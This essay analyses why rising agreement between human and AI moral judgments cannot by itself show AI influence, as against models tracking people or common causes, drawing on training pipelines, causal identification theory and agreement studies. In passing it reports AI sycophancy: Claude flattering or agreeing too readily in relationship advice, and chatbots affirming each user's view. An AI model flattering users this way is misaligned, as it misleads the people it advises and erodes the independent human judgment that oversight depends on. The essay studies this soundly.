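# Why agreement between human and AI moral judgments does not show that AI changed people's minds

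## How moral judgments pass from people to models and back

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, how to treat a spouse, a colleague or an ageing parent. The answers contain moral judgments even when nobody uses the word "moral". Researchers and developers often compare these answers with the ones people give to the same questions. If the two match more closely now than they did a few years ago, people may have adopted the judgments in the models' answers. But developers may equally have trained the models on people's changing views, or something else, such as a court case or a new argument, may have influenced people and models separately. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how moral judgments get into a model and how they get back out to people.

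### How a model takes in moral judgments

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts a model until it predicts well which token, or short chunk of text, comes next in a huge body of writing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. Nobody marks anything as right or wrong at this stage, but the text is full of moral judgments, from advice columns to court opinions to arguments in comment threads. A model can hardly predict the next line of an argument about adultery without learning what people think of adultery.

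Researchers have found traces of this inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training. Pretraining alone had produced separate internal patterns for five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), each distinct from social convention. Later training altered those patterns selectively. Such patterns are not themselves moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) came closer to measuring judgments, using an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the set of moral labels that fit together best by a model's own predictions. On two standard moral test sets, these labels were more accurate than the answers of ordinary pretrained models and chatbots, and training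 on them worked at least as well as training on human labels. Because people wrote the reference answers, the result suggests that the pretraining text already contained much of what human labellers would have taught.

Pretraining text also has a cutoff date. The web pages used to train Claude Opus 4 ran up to March 2025, according to the company document quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A model with a later cutoff takes in the views people formed between the two dates.

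After pretraining, developers pay people, called raters, to judge model outputs or moral cases, and use those judgments to train or test models. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters compare two responses and say which they prefer. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Raters' preferences between particular answers therefore also shape the model's answers to questions that no rater saw.

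Such a preference may reflect little moral conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a value judgment on the spot, from whatever considerations are salient, and sometimes answer without having a view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. People's answers also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time. Some of this looked like noise and some like a change in how they decided. For the less stable participants, simple AI models trained on their answers predicted less accurately as time went on.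 A developer who wants a model to fit people's judgments therefore has a reason to keep collecting new ones.

The remaining source is a set of principles written by the developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out at length the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic has Claude help turn the document into material that can train later versions, by writing conversations in which the constitution matters, writing responses that fit it, and ranking possible responses.

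Anthropic tried to correct one fault in Claude's advice with little work from human raters. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude flattered users or agreed with them too readily in 25% of conversations about relationships. The company studied how real users push back, built artificial relationship problems from those patterns, had Claude write two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, did this half as often when giving relationship advice, but too much else had changed between versions for the company to attribute the improvement to the new data alone.

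OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text to it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company argues that smarter models will still need such a document, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs between values to make. The people who have to make these choices read the same news as everyone else.

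### How the judgments travel back

Moral judgments pass from models back to people most directly through advice. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, but that probably understates the moral content. Whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, for example, is a moral question that would most likely be counted under relationships. According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsday, "self-expression", a category that includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled as a share of ChatGPT messages between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9%. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that millions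 of people have explored religious teaching or confessed using chatbots that pose as spiritual guides or even deities.

Conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral judgments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot. When the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push judgments in one direction, participants' judgments shifted, and the effect was larger two weeks later. But chatbots instructed to persuade are a special case, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary advice changes judgments.

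Models' moral judgments also reach people more slowly, through published text. People publish articles, speeches and posts that a model drafted, and readers absorb the moral framing, often without knowing that it came from a model. The same pages are still on the web when a developer gathers text for the next model. Developers also train models on model output deliberately. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data from other models, alongside public web material and user data, among the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

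A model's moral judgments can also reach people through other people. A woman who has asked a chatbot whether she owes her estranged father a visit may repeat the answer to her brother, who repeats it at work. *Exposure* means contact with a model's moral output, either directly or through other people and texts, so a person who has never used a chatbot can still have a lot of it.

### Agreement, influence, tracking and common cause

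One question will serve to illustrate the terms: is it wrong for a parent to read a sixteen-year-old's private messages without telling her?

*Agreement* is how closely people's and a model's answers to the same moral questions match at one time. If most parents surveyed this month say the reading is wrong, and the model gives the same answer, they agree on this question.

*Convergence* is a rise in agreement over time, whichever side changed. Suppose most parents judged the reading acceptable in 2022, while the model's answer was "wrong", and by 2026 most parents also judged it wrong. This would be convergence, but so would a case where the parents kept their view and a newer model's answer was "acceptable".

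*AI influence* is a difference in people's judgments that would not exist if neither they nor the people around them had encountered the model's output. Suppose a father who is about to look through his daughter's phone asks a chatbot first. The reply emphasizes how she would feel if she found out, and from then on he thinks looking through it is wrong. This is AI influence if, without the chatbot, he would still think it acceptable today. If his wife would have talked him out of it that same evening, the chatbot's effect doesn't count as AI influence, even if he credits the chatbot. The definition includes the people around them because the father may go on to persuade a neighbour who has never used a chatbot, and the neighbour's change counts as well.

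Identifying AI influence therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. A transcript records the father's question and the reply, but not what he would otherwise have thought. Anthropic concedes that its million conversations do not answer "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?"

*Tracking* is the reverse process, in which a model comes to match people because its developer trains it on their newer judgments. Parents might change their minds without AI's influence, perhaps because their grown children have told them what the snooping was like. Raters who have changed their minds this way start to give lower ratings to responses that defend snooping. The developer trains the next model on those ratings, and the new model answers "wrong" where the old one answered "acceptable". Parents who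 post their new opinion online also supply this signal through pretraining data.

Developers sometimes deliberately use people's moral judgments to shape models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible responses to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI then adopted some changes to the Spec where people disagreed with it. A single survey cannot show whether the participants' views had shifted, but these changes gave public judgment a path to model behaviour, which is necessary for models to track people's views. The model's earlier training on human preferences also contributed to the 80% agreement.

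A *common cause* is an event, argument or trend that separately moves people and models towards the same view. For example, suppose parents are divided over whether it is wrong to read a teenager's messages, and the model's answer varies with the wording of the question. A court then rules that a teenager has a right to private correspondence. Parents read about the ruling, and most come to think that reading the messages is wrong. The developer's staff also read about it and add a principle on teenagers' privacy to the document that guides training. Parents and the model now give the same answer, although neither got it from the other.

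Tracking and common cause are easy to confuse because an outside event can start either one. They differ in how the event reaches the model. In tracking, the event changes the public's judgments, which then serve as the training signal. In a common cause, the event or argument reaches the public by one route and the developer, or the training text, by another. If the court had issued the same ruling but the public had not changed its judgments, pure tracking would have left the model unchanged, because the ratings and posts would have stayed the same. Under a common cause, the model would have changed anyway. A real ruling may well affect the model in both ways, since the web soon contains the ruling and thousands of parents' reactions to it.

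### A pool of raters in 2022 and 2026

Suppose a developer asks the same group of raters to judge the same 100 moral cases, yes or no, in 2022 and again in 2026. In 2022, the majority of raters gives the same answer as the developer's 2022 model on 70 cases. In 2026, the majority gives the same answer as the 2026 model on 82.

Agreement between the majority and the model has risen from 70% to 82%. The 12 extra cases are a net gain, so the two may have begun to agree on 20 cases and stopped agreeing on 8. Both sides may also have changed, because the raters are four years older and the 2026 model is a different model. The rise could have come from AI influencing people, models tracking human judgments, a common cause, or a mixture of these.

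The developer can read the 82 as a better mark for the model only if the raters' judgments are independent of it. Suppose the model wrongly excuses employers who secretly read their staff's private messages. A rater who formed a view elsewhere marks the response down, which alerts the developer to the fault, but a rater who has absorbed the model's answer over years of use marks it up. The developer then trains the next model on that approval, which reinforces the fault while the score improves. This can happen without any rater cheating, though some do paste in a chatbot's answer as their own. Raters who make up their minds while rating may be especially open to a chatbot's influence, if its argument is the first that comes to mind.

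Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used a mathematical model to show what happens when nobody allows for this circularity. One AI system and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's last broadcast estimate. The AI then pools everyone's results and broadcasts a new estimate. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, which represents how strongly developers train on human preferences, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight λ₂. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice, and the AI then learns from the double-counted results.

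Each trip around the loop multiplies a belief's weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is at most 1, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled beliefs, and everyone's estimate converges to the true value with probability 1. If the product is greater than 1, the recycled beliefs gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the probability of converging to the true value is zero. The group instead grows confident in a false value that depends on its early errors. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both greater than 0.1.

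This model assumes that people never talk to one another. Its threshold is less alarming for large populations than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking and abilities that AI gains from sources other than people also counteract the loop. The model also assumes that a true value exists, which not everyone accepts for moral questions. But double counting can happen without any of these assumptions. If raters got an answer from an AI model, a developer who treats their approval as outside evidence for that answer is counting the AI model's own output as a reason to trust it.

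Anthropic's case for human oversight depends on people being able to catch such faults. Askell and colleagues write that a given version of Claude could have mistaken views or harmful values, and that humans must be able to identify and correct them. They also expect more and more human thinking to pass through conversations with AI. The people checking Claude would then lose their independence from the model they are checking.

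AI influence, as defined above, covers both good and bad advice, so its presence does not show whether people's judgment got better or worse. The father with his daughter's phone may have learned something true about trust that he had overlooked. Askell and colleagues, who regard moral knowledge as still evolving, allow that Claude's understanding of ethics may one day exceed ours. But even if raters reached a sounder view through the model, their agreement on those cases could not serve as independent evidence that the view is sound.

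## Why the same rise in agreement fits three causal accounts

The developer in the last example saw the raters' majority match its model on 82 cases, up from 70. It is tempting to reason that people used the model for four years, now answer more as it does, and so must have picked up its views. The argument against that inference has three premises:

1. Data on a rise in agreement consist of the answers that people and models gave before and after, and nothing else.
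2. AI influence, tracking and a common cause can each produce exactly those answers.
3. If several accounts would each produce the same answers, the answers alone give no reason to prefer one account to another.

So a rise in agreement gives no reason to prefer AI influence to the other two explanations. AI influence may still be real, and even large, but anyone who believes in it needs other evidence. Few people would dispute premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 can be proved in a simple case, where the three processes leave the same traces in the answers. It needs a proof because it sounds too strong, since one would expect such different processes to leave different traces.

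### Three numbers and five unknowns

Suppose a researcher takes a large number of moral issues and scores the average human judgment on each, on a scale from acceptable to wrong, in 2022 and again in 2026. The researcher scores the developer's 2022 and 2026 models on the same scale. For each issue, dH is the change in people's judgment and dM is the change in the model's. Two equations let each side affect the other:

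dH = b·dM + u

dM = g·dH + v

Here b is the strength of AI influence, meaning how many points a one-point move in the model's judgment on an issue causes people's judgment to move. Likewise, g is the strength of tracking, meaning how many points a one-point move in people's judgment causes the model's to move. Everything else that moved people goes into u, and everything else that moved the model goes into v. A court ruling that moved both is part of both u and v, so a common cause makes u and v correlate.

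From the answers, the researcher can calculate the variance of dH (how widely people's changes were spread across the issues), the variance of dM, and the covariance of the two, which is positive if people and the model tended to move the same way on the same issues. That makes three numbers. There are five unknowns: b, g, the variance of u, the variance of v, and the covariance of u and v. (The average changes would supply two more numbers, but they bring in two more unknowns, the averages of u and v.)

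Let both variances be 1 and the covariance 0.6.

If AI influence is the only cause, then g is 0, and u and v are unrelated. The model's changes come from v alone, so v has variance 1. If b is 0.6, the model contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the variance of people's changes, and u contributes the other 0.64. The covariance is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, as required.

With tracking alone, the two sides switch roles. People change for their own reasons, with variance 1, and the model takes on 0.6 of each change and adds its own variation, with variance 0.64. The covariance is again 0.6.

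If there is only a common cause, b and g are both 0. A shared factor with variance 0.6 affects human and model judgments equally, and each also has a separate component with variance 0.4. Each therefore has a total variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6, the variance of the shared factor.

| Account | b | g | Variance of u | Variance of v | Covariance of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI influence only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
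| Tracking only | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Common cause only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Influence and tracking in equal strength | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| People react against the model, with a strong common cause | −0.3 | 0 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each row gives the same three numbers, and each can produce the same rise in agreement. Suppose that in 2022 people's positions and the model's positions each had variance 1 across the issues, with a correlation of 0.2, and that the later changes were uncorrelated with these starting positions. By 2026 each variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the correlation has doubled to 0.4, whichever row's account is true.

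In the last row of the table, the model's changes push people away from its view, but people and model still move together because something else moves both. Any values of b and g will fit, provided their product is not 1. The variance of u is 1 − 1.2b + b² and the variance of v is 1 − 1.2g + g², both of which are always positive, and the covariance of u and v is 0.6 − b − g + 0.6bg. We therefore cannot tell from the three numbers even whether AI influence is positive or negative.

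The equations leave out influence that moves people towards judgments the model gave from the start. A researcher could test for this by checking whether people moved most on the issues where they started furthest from the model. But people may have moved that way even without the model. If a model was trained mostly on text by young city-dwellers, the public might reach similar judgments ten years later simply because those people had grown older and made up more of the population.

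*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a survey of causal methods in machine learning, illustrates this general difficulty with storks, whose frequency is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, all three explanations can produce exactly the same range of joint data on storks and births.

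### More data and more assumptions

Asking more people about more issues would measure the correlation more precisely but would not help determine b, since every row of the table implies the same correlation of 0.6. With 100 independent issues, the margin of error around 0.6 runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. With 10,000, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61.

Economists distinguish statistical inference from *identification*. Statistical inference deals with the error that comes from a limited sample. Identification concerns whether an unlimited sample, combined with stated assumptions, would rule out all but one causal account. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls identification the more fundamental problem of the social sciences.

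The developer can settle on one account only by making strong assumptions. Ruling out common causes, so that u and v are uncorrelated, leaves four unknowns but only three observed numbers. Influence alone, tracking alone and the equal mixture all still fit. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024) applies the same pair of equations to demand and supply, with price and quantity in place of people and models, and also concludes that three observed numbers cannot determine four unknowns when the disturbances are uncorrelated. If the developer also assumes that there was no tracking, b must be 0.6. But a colleague who instead assumes no influence will conclude from the same spreadsheet that g is 0.6 and b is 0.

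Milder assumptions give a range for b. If neither side reacts against the other, common causes never push people and models in opposite directions, and the feedback between the two sides dies down (bg is less than 1), then b must lie between 0 and 0.6. This rules out very strong influence but still allows for none. If an event could have pushed people and models apart, the upper limit no longer holds. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

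A different kind of data can help more than additional data of the same kind. Suppose the developer overhauls its training after 2026, and the variance of v, the model's own changes, becomes four times as large. If only AI influence was at work before, the variance of people's changes should rise from 1 to 2.08 and the covariance from 0.6 to 2.4. Under tracking alone or a common cause alone, neither would change. The comparison cannot distinguish tracking from a common cause, and it can reveal influence only if b and g stayed the same and whatever prompted the overhaul did not also alter what was changing people's judgments.

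Economists use shifts in variance in a related way to find out which disturbances move a market, but the shifts do not always differ enough to be useful. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* examines oil-market data in which the variances of two of the three disturbances changed by factors of about 0.49 and 0.26. The analysis found a 60% probability that these two factors were equal, so the variance shifts alone could identify only one of the three disturbances.

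Records of what a model told each person would also help. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that researchers can sometimes recover a prediction's effect on the outcome it predicts from observational data if the data include the predictions themselves, because predictions contain accidental inaccuracies. By analogy, if a chatbot gave two very similar fathers different answers by accident, a later difference between the fathers would be informative about the effect of those answers. Random assignment creates such differences deliberately by using a lottery to decide who sees the model's output.

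### Manski's mirror

Manski named the reflection problem after a mirror. Someone who had never seen a mirror would notice that a person and their image move almost simultaneously, but could not tell whether the image was causing the person's movements, the image was reflecting them, or both were responding to some outside stimulus. Observing any number of people and their images would not settle the question without some knowledge of optics and human behaviour.

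If we know how a mirror works, we can tell that a person's movement causes the reflection's. We can't identify the cause of a rise in agreement between people and AI models this way, because people's judgments reach the models, the models' judgments reach people, and news reaches both. All three accounts are therefore possible, but knowing how the system works doesn't tell us how much each contributed.

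Members of a group tend to behave alike, either because each responds to what the others do or because they have similar backgrounds and live in similar conditions. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows how hard these explanations are to separate, even when the researcher knows who belongs to which group and no unmeasured feature of the group affects behaviour. Suppose each person's behaviour is β times the group's average behaviour, plus γ times some characteristic z, plus chance. If everyone in a group has the same z, the group average is γz/(1 − β). This average equals z whether people ignore one another (β = 0, γ = 1) or give equal weight to the group's behaviour and z (β = γ = 0.5).

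In Manski's problem, the group average consists of the same people whose behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas the two equations above describe two separate quantities that affect each other. Anyone measuring AI influence faces both problems, because its definition includes changes that spread from person to person. If β is 0.5, a chatbot that directly moves every member of a group by one point ends up moving the group's average by two points.

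A trained model is also something like an average of the people it learned from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an early system that researchers trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. A crowd worker from Ohio who has never heard of Delphi will probably agree with it on many cases, because people tend to be near the average of their own group.

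### Common causes and separate trends

AI influence, tracking and common cause match the three possibilities in a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it for two events, A and B, that occur together more often than they would by chance (p(A and B) > p(A)·p(B)). According to the principle, either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, A and B must no longer correlate once we know whether C occurred.

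Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on a bad night and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. Once we know whether the food was bad, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't help predict whether the other is.

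A researcher could test this for moral judgments by separating the issues touched by a court ruling or famous scandal from those that weren't, then checking whether people's and models' judgments still moved together within each group. If they didn't, the events would be a plausible explanation. If some correlation remained, AI influence would not necessarily be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that when there are two common causes, accounting for one leaves a correlation due to the other, so the researcher would need to account for every common cause before attributing the remaining correlation to AI.

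Studying the correlations more closely also cannot rule out an unlisted common cause. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that, for any finite set of correlations, one can always enlarge the mathematical description to include a common cause for each. As critics of this approach object, such a cause may not correspond to anything in the world. So the fact that a common cause can fit the data is little evidence that it exists, and the same is true of AI influence.

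San Pedro's title comes from an objection to Reichenbach by the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), Sober argues that two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate even if neither causes the other and nothing causes both. In his example, sea levels in Venice over eight years are 22, 23, 24, 25, 28, 29, 30 and 31, and bread prices in Britain are 4, 5, 6, 10, 14, 15, 19 and 20. Both are above their own averages in the same four years, and their correlation is 0.99.

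Human and AI moral judgments could easily move in the same direction for unrelated reasons, which is a fourth account of rising agreement. For example, each year slightly more parents might think it wrong to read a teenager's messages, because phones hold more private material than they used to. Each new AI model might also condemn it slightly more often, because its developer is responding to complaints about advice on tracking employees by making its models more cautious about anything covert. People and models would then agree more and more, even though neither trend caused the other and they had no common cause.

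Philosophers disagree about whether Sober's example refutes Reichenbach. The main reply to Sober is that the years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, since a high sea level this year makes a high one likely next year, so the frequencies in the table do not estimate the probabilities that the principle is about. In Kevin Hoover's version, as San Pedro reports it, the example contains an association in a sample but no genuine correlation. In Daniel Steel's, a mixture of two periods can show a dependence that neither period shows by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same reply might exclude the theatre troupe and many other standard examples, since an actor who is ill today is likely to be ill tomorrow. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to defuse the counterexample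 and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. On either side of the dispute, two rising lines alone do not establish a causal link.

Comparing year-to-year changes instead of levels gives some protection. In Sober's figures, this cuts the correlation from 0.99 to 0.47, a value that seven pairs of changes could easily produce by chance. Comparing changes across many issues, as in the two equations, also removes any drift that all the issues share. Neither method helps distinguish between influence, tracking and a common cause.

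### Influence without convergence

AI can also influence moral judgments without any convergence. Suppose 60% of parents said in 2022 that reading a teenager's messages is wrong, 60% say so in 2026, and the model's answer was "wrong" in both years. Suppose also that, without chatbots, news stories in between about adults who befriend children online in order to abuse them would have lowered the figure to 45%. Chatbots then kept 15% of parents from changing their minds. By the definition used here, that is a large AI influence, even though agreement between parents and the model did not change.

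The model's judgments may also move away while people's move towards them. For example, on a scale from 0 (acceptable) to 10 (wrong), parents might start at 4 and the 2022 model at 7. The model's influence alone moves parents to 6, but the developer revises its principles on privacy, and the 2026 model is at 9.5. The gap has grown from 3 points to 3.5, even though the model changed parents' minds.

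Sometimes influence reduces agreement between human and AI judgments. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of how predictions change what they predict, discusses systems that warn schools which students are likely to drop out. If the warnings work, teachers step in, the students stay, and the predictions turn out wrong. A chatbot's moral advice could also reduce agreement if people found it preachy and became more opposed to it.

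Flattery is even harder to detect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to affirm users' perspectives rather than question them. If a chatbot tells a father he is right to read the messages and tells the mother she is right not to, each may keep a view that the other would otherwise have talked them out of, and a survey would show no change in either parent's view.

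In the two equations, if b is 0.6, g is 0, v has variance 1 and the covariance of u and v is −0.6, then the covariance between people's changes and the model's is exactly 0. The negative covariance of u and v means that people's other reasons for changing tended to push them the opposite way from the model. A developer who finds no convergence therefore can't conclude that its raters are still independent of its models.

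### Wide use and the simplest explanation

Many readers will find it too cautious to doubt that AI changed people's minds, since influence looks like the simplest explanation when people consult chatbots all day and then start to agree with them. A large share of the population now talks to chatbots, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people increasingly use them for everyday decisions. Researchers have also begun to test the effect directly. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), for example, uses two preregistered studies to examine whether a chatbot can shift people's moral inclinations and whether the shift lasts.

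In the two equations, though, influence is no simpler than the other two accounts, because each has three adjustable numbers. Influence alone has b and two variances, tracking alone has g and two variances, and a common cause alone has the variance of the shared factor and those of the two separate parts. There are also three observed numbers, so each account fits them perfectly.

Wide use of AI is a good reason to think AI influence likely before looking at any agreement data. Someone might therefore start with a 40% probability that influence is the main explanation, 30% for tracking, 20% for a common cause and 10% for no link. They then learn that people and models moved together across thousands of issues. Setting shared drift aside, unconnected changes would almost never produce that pattern, so the last 10% is divided among the other three in proportion. Influence rises to about 44%,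 tracking to 33% and a common cause to 22%. Influence is slightly more probable than before, but it is still four-thirds as likely as tracking.

This assumes that each account made a covariance of about 0.6 equally probable in advance. Someone might expect influence to be weak, perhaps because experiments had found small effects. A covariance as high as 0.6 would then count against influence as the main explanation, but that judgment would rest on the experiments, which are a different kind of evidence.

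Wide use also makes AI judgments more likely to track human ones, because it gives developers more conversations and ratings to train on. And it can raise agreement between people and the chatbots they use without changing anyone's mind, if people choose a chatbot that already agrees with them.

More surveys of agreement will not lead people who start with different beliefs to the same conclusion. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026), a paper on government spending, restates a result by the economists Baumeister and Hamilton about cases where the data can only narrow an unknown to a range. Within that range, a person's beliefs stay proportional to their initial beliefs, even with an infinite sample. In the two equations, the range for b covers every possible value. In 1991, Manski described the same stalemate over whether people's behaviour depends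 on that of their group. Many economists regarded such effects as spurious, while sociologists treated them as fundamental. Manski thought both views could persist because the available data on behaviour could not readily distinguish between them.

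## What measurements of agreement show, and what an archived model adds

Some of the closest matches between human and AI moral judgments involve people who gave their answers before ChatGPT existed. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 16 scenarios with human ratings and then had it rate 464 more, from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, and the human ratings came from five papers published between 2015 and 2022. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

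ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so these people can't have got their views from it. More likely, the model had learned from text by people much like them. A developer who measures a correlation of 0.95 today therefore can't treat the figure itself as a sign of AI influence. Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because the model, the questions or the group of people answering has changed.

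### When the model changes

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several models with one fixed set of human answers. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. A dilemma counted as "yes" if more than 60% of people answered yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, matched the human result on 26.6% of the dilemmas, and GPT-4, from 2023, matched it on 41.9%. Because the human answers were the same throughout, this rise of 15 percentage points cannot reflect a change in people's views.

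Better models may not account for all of it either. Nie and colleagues calculated the older models' answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but asked chat models such as GPT-4 to name an answer, and they warn against comparing the two groups. Within the older group, agreement rose from 26.6% for one version of GPT-3 to 32.3% for an early GPT-3.5, then fell to 20.2% for the next GPT-3.5. The scoring also matters, because people were divided on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, more than GPT-4.

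More recent figures are much higher. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases, with three people from a group of five judging each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88–89% of them. This doesn't show that agreement has risen from GPT-4's 42%, because the questions were so different. People in the later study agreed with one another 88% of the time, while nearly half of the earlier dilemmas had split people about evenly.

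Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models why they judged an action wrong, having them choose from ten principles such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap between people and models was 0.35, compared with 0.42 among people and 0.69 among the three leading models. So people and models often reached the same verdict for different reasons. With only five human judges, the gap between 0.35 and 0.42 is weak evidence, but repeating the measurement over time could be useful. Someone persuaded by a chatbot's argument may well adopt its reasons as well as its verdict. Growing overlap in reasons would therefore suggest influence a little more strongly than growing overlap in verdicts, although training a model on people's newer explanations would also increase the overlap in reasons.

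Agreement can also fall when a developer replaces a model. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two ChatGPT models with version dates five weeks apart whether to pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. They asked each model 1,000 times. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and most of its other answers were evasive. Pfeffer and colleagues consider these results similar to human survey results. The newer o1-mini, which OpenAI had built to reason at length before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. Asked whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time.

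A researcher who compared ChatGPT with the public in August 2024 and again that September could thus have reported a large change in agreement, even though public opinion about trolley dilemmas had presumably not changed. This shows that a change of version can be enough to alter the result, but two famous dilemmas, each in one wording, can't establish that newer models are more utilitarian in general.

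The same holds for two models with almost the same name. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test*, gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two successive versions of GPT-3.5. People were somewhat more willing to approve of a harmful act when it was impersonal, like diverting a runaway boxcar, than when it was personal, like pushing someone in front of it. The difference was 0.7 standard deviations for people, 2.2 for the first version and 12 for the second. The 12 also reflects how little the model's answers varied from run to run, but the two versions clearly responded to the framing very differently.

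Newer models may not agree with people more than older ones do. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study which found that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it worse at mimicking people, and that this effect has grown with each generation of models.

### When the questions change

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

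In one scenario, someone cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, and the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. When the purpose was instead "to shave him", people's average rose to 0.48, while the model's rating barely changed, at −3.82. People also approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, but the model rated both at about 3.8.

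All four models are now old, and some of the altered scenarios are odd (in one, somebody closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito), so current models might do much better. But the result is a reason for caution when comparing agreement over several years. Developers replace test questions that have become too familiar, and here the correlation fell by a third to a half when new questions were used with the same models and similar people.

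A correlation near 1 can also hide real differences. On the original scenario about executing surrendering troops, people's average rating was −2.49 and GPT-4o-mini's was −4. If a chatbot's influence made people much harsher about such cases, their ratings would move closer to the model's, but a correlation already at 0.99 could hardly reflect the change.

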